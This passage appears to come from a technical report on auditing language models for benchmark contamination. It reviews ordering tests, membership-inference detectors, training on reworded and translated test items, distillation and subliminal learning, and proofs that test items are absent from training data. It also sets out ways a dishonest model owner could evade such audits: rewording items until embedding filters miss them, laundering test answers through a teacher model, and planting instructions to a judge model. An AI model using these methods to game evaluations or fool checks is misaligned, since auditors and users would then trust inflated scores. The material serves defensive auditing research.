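To measure such gaps, they continued training a 160-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 200 reading-comprehension questions each appeared four times. They did this with five random seeds and subtracted the gap in matching runs without the questions. The last column of the table applies the formula to the auditor's 500 items.

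| What the model trained on | e | Items needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 78 of 500 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | about 112 of 500 |
| The same words, shuffled | 0.44 | about 179 of 500 |
| Answers or explanations only | about 0 | not detectable |

An owner who trained on 70 exact items could therefore gain up to 14 percentage points and still have a fair chance of passing. The test is probably weaker than these figures suggest. Shihab and colleagues found nine settings with small samples where the formula predicted 80% detection but the true rate was between 1% and 74%. Their model was also trained on every question four times in only 400 updates. One copy in an update of 50 billion tokens would presumably leave a much fainter trace, and if e fell below about 0.16, the test would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the training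 even if the owner had used all 500 items. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test can check for a trace just after the model has been trained on a passage, but here the auditor has only the finished model.

### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for contamination using the order of the items in the benchmark file. If the items were shuffled before the file was released, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model that memorised the file may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. The test's false-positive rate is known because the order was random.

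The basic test compares the log-probability that the model gives the whole file with its log-probabilities for m shuffled versions:

p = (number of shuffled versions that the model finds likelier + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffled versions of the file than to the original, the p-value is 3/100. A model that was not trained on the file would get a p-value that low only 3% of the time.

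This version can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle within each block. For each one they calculate

s = log-probability in the original order − average log-probability when shuffled

and use a t-test to check whether the average s is above zero. Suppose five blocks give 2.1, 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 1.3. The average is 1.0 and its standard error is 0.42, so t is about 2.36 and p is about 0.04.

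To find out how much exposure the test can detect, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items each. Every test set that appeared ten or more times gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The three that appeared once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which is no evidence of exposure. One of these, OpenbookQA, had 500 items, like the auditor's set. In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

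They also tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and three smaller models on public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. They infer from the earlier experiment that these models are unlikely to have seen most of the test sets more than 2 to 10 times. They add that failing to reject a hypothesis isn't direct evidence for it.

In the worked case, passing the ordering test would be very weak evidence that the items were absent from training. The auditor sent each item to version 1 separately, so the owner's log contains 500 separate records. If the owner trains on these in random order among billions of other texts, the auditor's list never appears in sequence, so the model could memorise every answer and still pass. The test also needs the model's log-probabilities for whole texts, which a closed API may not provide.

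### Detectors in recent evaluations

Membership inference tries to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. The standard measure for a detector is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random seen text a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that membership inference barely beat guessing in most settings on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attributed many apparent successes to differences between the seen and unseen texts, such as their dates.

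*CheckMIABench* (2026) removes those differences by using texts that the Pythia models were trained on before and after step 97,000 of the same run. A classifier given only the texts couldn't tell the two groups apart. Without those differences, no method had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Weak signals from single texts can add up over a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that work on whole datasets, using 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one of their experiments, each method had to decide 32 times whether a Pythia model had trained on a sample of 2,000 documents:

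- LLM Dataset Inference combines several loss-based measures and compares the suspect texts with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen. It was right 28 times, and its four errors were all failures to detect training on a collection of web pages.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write the unseen texts. It was right 12 times, worse than tossing a coin.
- CoDeC checks whether showing the model another example from the dataset makes a text easier to predict, on the theory that this helps less if the model already knows the dataset. It flagged every sample, including those that the model hadn't trained on, so it was right 16 times.

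LLM Dataset Inference was the best of the three because it had a well-matched unseen set, which the auditor's sealed items would provide. It produced false positives when the reference texts differed from the suspect ones. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of where the training data came from are a better basis for claims about contamination than statistical tests, which can serve as additional evidence.

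Reinforcement learning makes detection harder, and developers now use it heavily to train models to reason. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did, and the best detector had an AUC of 0.89. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, the detectors that had worked became less accurate, but the model still scored about 5 points higher than one trained only on clean data.

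When they instead fine-tuned an advanced reasoning model on the questions as the last step of its training, nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not seen. If the model's loss drops on both the revealed items and the auditor's sealed ones, comparing the two may not show whether it was trained on the revealed items.

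The owner could also use the test items as reinforcement learning tasks, rewarding the model for correct answers without training it to reproduce any text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors of this kind of training had average AUCs of only 0.42 to 0.59. Their own method asks the model to solve a problem and then to give a different solution. It compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two answers, because a model rewarded for one line of reasoning tends to stay on it. The average AUC was 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another. The method is far too weak to support an accusation over a single item, but it might be useful over 500 items with matched sealed items for comparison.

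### Reciting text that was not in the data

A model that recites an item word for word seems to give the owner away. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, checked this by deleting recited texts from the training data and training again:

1. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
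2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where it produced exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same openings.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a recited sequence. About 1% of the completions remained.

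The researchers searched the original data for texts similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences. For every one, they found near-copies that the filter had missed. With stricter filters, more of the remaining completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that the models were creatively reinventing the deleted texts. They also showed that someone can deliberately train a model to recite a text using a dataset that shares no long stretch with it.

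The auditor's windows in the worked case are 50 tokens long, the same length as the deleted sequences. Suppose the owner correctly proves that none of the 75,500 windows is in the dataset, and version 2 then recites half an item. The proof is still valid because it covers only exact matches. Zhang and colleagues count the recitation of long, unpredictable text as sound evidence of training, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the model may have been trained on a near-copy instead of the text itself.

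If version 2 can recite a test item, that could still undermine the claim that it was exposed to the item indirectly. The auditor can first check whether the item is predictable by giving the same opening to version 1, whose weights the owner committed before the audit. If version 1 can't complete the item and version 2 can, version 2 probably learned it from something in the new data. An item that the auditor wrote and never published doesn't have near-copies all over the web, as a famous quotation does, so the auditor should search for near-copies in the audit log and the committed dataset.

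### A cross-check on a proof

Tests of the model can reveal mistakes in a proof because they don't depend on the owner's declared data. If version 2's loss is significantly lower on the revealed items than on the sealed ones, the owner can't explain the gap by saying the revealed items are easier. The cause may be a bug in the proof software, a base model that had already seen the items, or a dataset that contains them in another form. Without a proof, the test result would be easier to dispute, since the owner could answer it with a forged training log.

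A random check of 1% of training updates would probably miss ten passes over the items if each pass took a single update, but ten copies may leave a clear trace in the weights that a test of the finished model could find. One copy would be much harder to find, though Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy barely affected the score. This is somewhat reassuring, but Wang and colleagues' reasoning models had inflated scores and showed little trace of the items, so a test that finds no trace shouldn't replace any part of the proof.

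The auditor could also compare the scores themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with model evaluation, describes a method called ConStat that compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark. In the worked case, the sealed items would serve as the reference benchmark. If version 2 would score 60% on both halves without having trained on test items, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone. The auditor would then have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of about 8 points. With only 100 sealed items, the inflation would have to be about 13 points for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

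If the auditor had 500 sealed items, it could use those to score version 2. The old items would still be useful for comparing version 2 with version 1. But the sealed items count as revealed once the auditor sends them through the owner's API, so version 3 would need a new sealed set.

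## Experiments with reworded and translated test items

Suppose the owner has another model reword all 500 items, adds the results to version 2's training data and includes them in its commitment. If the rewording is thorough, none of the auditor's 75,500 windows will match anything in the dataset, and the training proof will still be valid. The owner will have kept its promise not to train on the exact items. Researchers have trained models on altered copies of a test to find out how much an owner would gain this way.

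### Rewording a whole test set

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, altered three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM-8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short Python tasks). They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword an item, ran a contamination check on the result, and tried again if the check found a match. In one problem about selling duck eggs, "lay" becomes "produce" and "breakfast" becomes "morning meal", but every number stays the same. For code, they changed the names, the style and the implementation. They also translated MMLU questions into Chinese and HumanEval solutions into other programming languages.

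They then trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama on the copies and tested them on the original items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After reworded copies | After translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 (C) |
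| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM-8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | not reported |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM-8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not reported |

After training on reworded answers, a model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-4's score of 67.0% on HumanEval. On MMLU and GSM-8K, the gains may be larger than the table shows, because the models without this training had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones had none. The training was heavy, though, with 16 passes through the reworded copies for MMLU.

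Yang and colleagues also tested the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data. For each of three MMLU subjects, they mixed 100 pairs of an item and its reworded or translated copy with 100 random pairs. A search for ten-word overlaps missed every copy. They also tried embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One model did well on reworded algebra and sociology questions but missed nearly all the Chinese translations. A multilingual model did well on the Chinese translations but missed most of the reworded questions on American history.

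Their own filter uses embeddings to find the training texts closest to an item, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is a copy. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on all the altered MMLU copies, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

### Recall, transfer and practice

At least three effects could raise a score after training of this kind. In terms of the problem about Mira's honey:

- Recall: the model has memorised that this text goes with the answer 1,750, and fails if someone changes the wording.
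- Transfer: training on one version of the problem helps the model with another version of the same problem.
- Practice: the model gets better at problems of this kind, including ones it has never seen in any form.

Yang and colleagues trained on copies of every item they tested, so their results can't separate transfer from practice.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found recall without the other two. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. With enough copies, the models solved nearly all the original problems. The researchers then reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. In both cases the models got almost nothing right, like models that had never seen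 the test. But these models were too small to do competition mathematics at all, so the experiment is weak evidence about a capable model that has half-learned a method and needs only a hint.

*Hubble* (2025) describes larger models trained with known test items in their pre-training data. A model trained on paraphrases of certain MMLU questions still failed the original questions. Even a change of format could prevent transfer. Inserting more multiple-choice copies of items from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, made the model worse at the fill-in-the-gap form of the same items.

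The results probably differ from Yang and colleagues' because of how often, and when, the models were trained on the altered items. Yang and colleagues ended training with many passes over the altered test, while the *Hubble* models' training data contained only a few paraphrases among 100 billion tokens or more. An owner who wants to cheat can do what Yang and colleagues did, but stray paraphrases in a web crawl are more like the *Hubble* case.

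### Translated items

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training on translated test sets raised scores on the English MMLU by 5% to 10%, even though the translations came from a fairly small model and were imperfect. French, German, Italian and Spanish translations raised scores more than Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on English training data plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items, then tested them in English. Every model's MMLU score rose with each increase in the share of translated items. From none of the translated items to all of them, Mistral 7B's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B's from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 1B's from 22.0% to 28.4%, and Qwen3 1.7B's from 55.3% to 58.1%.

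Not all of this is transfer, because the models with more exposure also had more training, and the researchers held no items out for comparison. Half of Llama's gain came with the first 10% of the items. For those items alone to produce that gain, the model would have had to correct nearly three-quarters of its previous wrong answers on them. The extra training seems more likely to have helped in some general way, perhaps by making the model better at the multiple-choice format. Mistral's pattern is easier to explain by transfer, since most of its gain came between 50% and 100% exposure.

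Each XQuAD question comes with a passage containing the answer, so knowing the question in advance matters less. Three models improved on XQuAD, while Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114 at full exposure.

A loss-based detector related to Min-K% Prob did no better than guessing on the English MMLU items. Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the three answers agree. Gemma's agreement rose from 27% to 85% with full exposure, but Mistral's rose only from 24% to 31%, even though its score had risen the most. The answers can also agree because a model is good at the subject in all three languages, so an auditor could not treat agreement as proof of exposure.

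### How many exposures it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) scattered exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks through pre-training data and held out 10,000 other questions. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, answered 52% of the held-out questions correctly. It answered 68% correctly when the questions had appeared four times in its training data, 82% when they had appeared 12 times, and 95% when they had appeared 144 times. From similar results for a model half that size, they estimate that one copy could raise accuracy by up to 3 percentage points.

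Schaeffer and colleagues' models needed far more copies before their scores rose. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies of MATH and jumped at about 100. Bordt and colleagues' tests only required a model to give the right option a higher probability than the others, while MATH required it to write out a whole solution, where one wrong step could lead to a wrong answer. A single copy of MATH still lowered the models' loss on the test set considerably, so loss may show exposure with far fewer copies than the score does.

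Later training can undo the effect. Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B on four copies of each question in four benchmarks partway through its pre-training, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. They explain this partly by weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each update multiplies what earlier updates contributed by 0.99997, so about 5% of a contribution remains after 100,000 updates. The effect faded even faster than this calculation predicts. But part of it remained when a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text.

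*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and again finds that the effect grows with the number of copies. It adds that the effect may never disappear completely at the highest number of copies.

In the worked case, the owner adds the items during the last 50 billion tokens, so there may be little later text to weaken their effect. But one copy of all 500 items is only 0.0002% of the update, whereas one copy of MATH was about 0.02% of the data for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model. A single accidental copy would therefore probably have little effect. An owner who repeats reworded items dozens of times in a short final stage could expect a much larger one, although these counts come from exact copies and only roughly apply to reworded items.

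### Reworded items in real training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for altered copies that nobody had planted. They searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train on. They call a text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the item. For each item, they took the texts with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge whether a sample of them were semantic duplicates.

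They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. They then applied the filters that several developers have described in their model reports. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

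Common exercises can turn up in training data without any cheating, so these figures are not evidence that cheating is widespread. One MBPP task, for example, is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code is likely to contain. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program generates from logical structures. Items that an auditor writes privately should also be less likely to have duplicates, unless they ask for something every textbook covers.

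Exact copies of test items also ended up in training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

### Gains on items the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of practice by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. The reworded copies of MuSR items were new stories with the same logical structure. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentage correct on the half used for training, then on the other half.

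| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on mysteries it had never seen in any form. It ended up close to its teacher's score of 91.6%. With a weaker teacher that scored 84.0%, it reached about 82%. The model seems to have learned how its teacher solves such mysteries and to have relied little on memorised answers.

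On MBPP, exact copies mostly raised scores on the copied items, while reworded copies raised scores on both halves by similar amounts. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other half is less certain. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely raised scores.

The same researchers also tested a smaller amount, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded mysteries, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those items than models trained without the mysteries, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other items. Spiesberger and colleagues describe four copies per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP and applied it to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the corpus. Ten passes also raised the count to 40 exposures per item. For Olmo 3, the gap on the other items is partly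 because the model trained without the mysteries got worse.

An auditor who kept 500 items sealed can't detect a practice gain by comparing the sealed and revealed halves if the gain is equal on both, as on MuSR.

### No agreed line between a paraphrase and practice

Gains from practice may be legitimate. A pupil who works through a hundred problems about jars and weights, and can then solve new ones, has learned to solve that kind of problem. If version 2 improves on unseen problems of the same kind, its score correctly measures its ability on such problems, but does not show that it reasons better in general.

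Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also tested related benchmarks. After training on MuSR copies, the model didn't improve on True Detective, another set of mysteries, but its score was close to chance both before and after, so it may have been too weak for the test to show anything. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary progress in Python.

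Someone could alter the honey problem to different degrees. They could replace "sells" with "gives away", translate the text into Chinese, change 12 jars to 15, replace the honey with paint, or write a lesson on problems that need a subtraction followed by a multiplication. Most people would call the translation a copy and the lesson teaching material, but there is no obvious point between them at which a version stops being a copy.

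Researchers differ on what counts as contamination. Yang and colleagues point to a GSM-8K training problem and a test problem that have the same structure but different names and numbers. The training problem's answer is 47 and the test problem's is 50, so a model that remembers the training problem can reuse its method but not its answer. They leave open whether this is contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition would include it, along with harder problems whose solution covers the test item.

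*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool for finding approximate matches in very large text collections, and lists 36 overlaps with benchmarks that only the approximate search flagged. One pair labelled "semantic contamination" concerns the fact that charges in a direct current flow in one direction. Any physics textbook would contain that fact, so a trainer could hardly promise to leave it out.

Yang and colleagues found that 79 of the 5,000 MATH test problems had a reworded copy even in the official MATH training set, which developers are meant to train on. For example, both sets ask how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11. An auditor who wants the owner to exclude paraphrases would have to define "paraphrase" in the agreement, preferably with examples of what counts and what doesn't.

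### A proof that no record is close in meaning

With a definition in hand, the owner could try to prove something about meaning. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is their cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The owner would have to prove that for every piece of text x in the committed dataset and every test item t,

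similarity(E(x), E(t)) < τ

where E is an agreed embedding model and τ an agreed threshold. No published system appears to do this at scale, so the figures below are rough estimates from related work.

Proving that reworded or translated test items are absent from the training data is much harder than proving it for exact text. In a sorted tree, two neighbouring hashes are enough to show that an item is absent. Embeddings have thousands of dimensions and no single order, so the owner would have to prove that the embedding of every piece of training text is correct and compare each one with every test item.

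The search is practical without a proof. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, the worked case's update of 50 billion tokens, roughly 200 GB, would take about 12 days on one GPU. Proving the same calculation would take about 380 years on one GPU, or about 20 weeks on a thousand. This estimate uses the speed that Xia and colleagues cite for proving a language model's output, adjusted for an embedding model of 8 billion parameters. An embedding model a hundred times smaller might cut the time to a day or two on a thousand GPUs, but would probably miss more copies.

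The comparisons add relatively little work. The update splits into 250 million pieces of 200 tokens, and comparing each with 500 items makes 125 billion comparisons. The similarities are one large matrix product, which the sumcheck protocol handles well. If checking each result against the threshold took 20 constraints, one GPU would need about a month at the million constraints per second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. The embeddings of the training text also don't depend on the items, so the owner could reuse them when the auditor brings a new test.

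Trusted hardware would avoid most of this computation. A protected machine could run the ordinary search and attest to the result using at most a few weeks of GPU time, but the auditor would again have to trust the manufacturer and whoever controls the building.

### Choosing the threshold

No similarity threshold cleanly separates copies from other texts. In Spiesberger and colleagues' samples, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and the share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. Even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% of pairs were duplicates. A threshold of 0.8 would miss many duplicates and still flag some pairs that are not duplicates.

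The right threshold also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra, where all the questions resemble each other, but would miss reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, a filter would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The auditor could set a separate threshold for each item by writing ten paraphrases and choosing a value just low enough to catch them all.

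False alarms would prevent even an honest owner from proving that no piece of training data was too close to a test item. If one unrelated piece in a million exceeded the threshold for a given item, there would be 250 false alarms per item and 125,000 in all. But the owner could delete all 125,000 pieces before training, which would remove only 0.05% of the data, and then prove the statement about the rest.

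Deleting duplicates removes a lot of training data if the test items resemble common exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP task. If an auditor's 500 items were equally common and shared no duplicates, the owner would have to delete 20% of its examples. That would remove a good deal of legitimate practice material, and version 2 might do worse on the audit as a result.

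### A trainer who knows the embedding model

Both sides must know the embedding model to agree on the proof, so a dishonest trainer can test its copies in advance. Yang and colleagues' rewording procedure already does this, because its check for whether to try again can be an embedding search. The trainer only has to repeat the procedure until the similarity falls below the threshold. It could also translate the item into a language that the embedding model handles badly, or hide it in a long record about something else. Embedding short, overlapping pieces of each record would make the item harder to hide, but there would be more pieces to prove.

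The auditor could respond by choosing the embedding model from a list after the trainer has committed to the dataset. The trainer could then be sure of hiding a copy only if it were distant from the original under every model on the list. This would help if the models make different mistakes, but a thorough paraphrase may well be distant under all of them.

### A language model as judge inside the proof

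A judge that reads both texts could apply a written definition, so it should do better than a threshold. It can't read every pair, because proving its answers for 125 billion pairs of about 1,000 tokens each would take over a million years on one GPU. Embeddings would have to narrow the search first, as in Yang and colleagues' filter. If the judge read only the 100 closest pieces for each item, it would have 50,000 pairs to read. At the speed Xia and colleagues cite, proving its answers would then take about 227 days on one GPU, or under six hours on a thousand. The owner would still have to prove all the embeddings to show that these are the closest pieces.

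Both parties need a judge with fixed weights that they can commit to, which rules out a closed service such as GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models as judges. The MBPP model caught 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs, while the CodeForces model caught 107 of 128 and wrongly flagged 3 of 384. At those rates, the models would wrongly flag 350 to 400 of 50,000 non-duplicate pairs, which the owner could delete.

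Missed duplicates are a bigger problem. If a judge misses 11% to 16% of rewordings at random, a trainer who can run the judge privately needs only six to nine attempts per item, on average, to find a rewording it misses. The trainer could also hide instructions to the judge inside a record. These error rates come from texts not written to deceive a judge, so they are probably too low for an auditor who suspects the owner to rely on.

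The finished proof would show that this embedding model gave every piece of the committed dataset a similarity below the threshold, or that this judge answered "no" for every pair on the shortlist. Experiments would still be needed to test whether the threshold was sensible or the judge was right. The proof would not cover an item whose content the trainer had split among several harmless-looking records, and without a training proof it would not show how the owner produced version 2's weights.

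A search by meaning would be more useful against accidents than against a determined cheat. If an owner carelessly trained on the audit log, the training data would include version 1's answers. Answers that restate the question should be close enough to the test items for the search to find them, but a bare answer such as "1,750" would not be.

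## Exposure through other models and generated data

A search by meaning can only find test content that is in version 2's training data. The owner could instead train a separate model on the 500 items, then train version 2 to imitate that model on unrelated tasks. Developers call this distillation, and call the two models the teacher and the student. Distillation is a standard way to improve small models, so using it would not look suspicious.

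### Distillation from a teacher that saw the test

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. The students never saw either benchmark. They trained on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) or reading-comprehension questions (RACE), together with the teacher's scores for the answer options. The error that training reduced was

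(1 − α) × error against the correct answers + α × distance from the teacher's scores

With α = 1, the student learned only from the teacher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for students trained on the medical questions. Guessing gives about 25%.

| Student | Contaminated teacher | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer BERT | none | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Two-layer BERT | two-layer BERT | 73.9 | 62.3 |
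| Two-layer BERT | 12-layer BERT | 59.4 | 47.0 |
| 12-layer GPT-2 | 12-layer GPT-2 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 37.0 |

BERT is a small language model from 2018. A two-layer version can't do advanced science, so nearly all of its 48-point gain on GPQA must come from the teacher's exposure to the answers. The paper has no scores for the Llama students when trained without a contaminated teacher, so their gain is unclear.

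The subject of the training questions mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced every medical question and answer with random characters, the two-layer BERT still scored 49% on GPQA. It also scored 49% with 500 training questions instead of 20,000.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, offer an explanation for how a student can learn a teacher's scores on memorised inputs that the student never saw. Suppose the teacher scores a pair of numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. If it gives (1, 1) a score of 2 and (2, 1) a score of 5, the weights must be 3 and −1. The student can then work out the teacher's score for any other input, including those the teacher memorised. If the teacher had only reported that both scores were positive, many different weights would fit.

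In another experiment from the same paper, a GPT-2 teacher model memorised random labels for 6,000 sequences of numbers, with 1,000 possible labels. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities for 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 65% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Since the labels were random, the student can't have found a general rule for them. The data was artificial, and the student trained on sequences of the same kind as those it was tested on.

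A training proof for any of these students would be valid. The teacher's scores are inputs to the updates, so the owner would have to commit to them along with the questions, but neither contains any test text. The proof doesn't cover how the teacher produced its scores.

### Hidden signals in ordinary text

These students had the teacher's scores, but a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's love of cats, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning.

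"Subliminal Learning" reports that a teacher model's traits can pass to a student through generated data, but that this depends on both starting from the same model. A preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The paper's theoretical explanation is that if both models start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved.

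Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start is not strictly necessary but helps a great deal. Between copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. Between models with different starting weights and a different data order, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

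The original work concerned traits such as favourite animals, and an answer key is a different kind of thing. Two later papers come closer to the auditor's problem:

- Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred skills between copies of one model. After training on a teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, or to 60% with a different adapter setting. They also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function, which is more like a list of memorised answers. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of it, but one trained on sampled text learned only the format of the answers.
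- Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used teachers trained on GPQA. One student scored 29.8% on GPQA after training on such a teacher's number sequences, and 28.3% after training on those of a clean teacher. With answers to ordinary questions in place of numbers, the scores were 31.3% and 26.3%.

In the second paper, the difference for number sequences is three questions out of 198, and most of the paper's results come from a single run, so this is weak evidence that test answers can pass through unrelated numbers. The difference for ordinary text is ten questions, which is more suggestive, but the experiment still needs repeating. The same student gained more on ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark, but that teacher had trained only on the official training questions, so the gain is in skill, not knowledge of the test.

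Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and that it often disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model.

An owner can easily meet the main condition for this kind of transfer, which is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. It could train one copy of version 1 on the test items, have that copy write unrelated text, and train another copy of version 1 on that text. Starting version 2 from committed weights makes the training proof much easier, but it also gives the teacher and student this shared start.

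### Generated data

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments, distilled samples and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answers after a developer has deleted the original questions. The risk depends on both the model that writes the data and the prompts it receives. Even a version 1 committed before the audit will write problems very similar to the test items if the owner pastes in the audit log and asks for "more problems like these".

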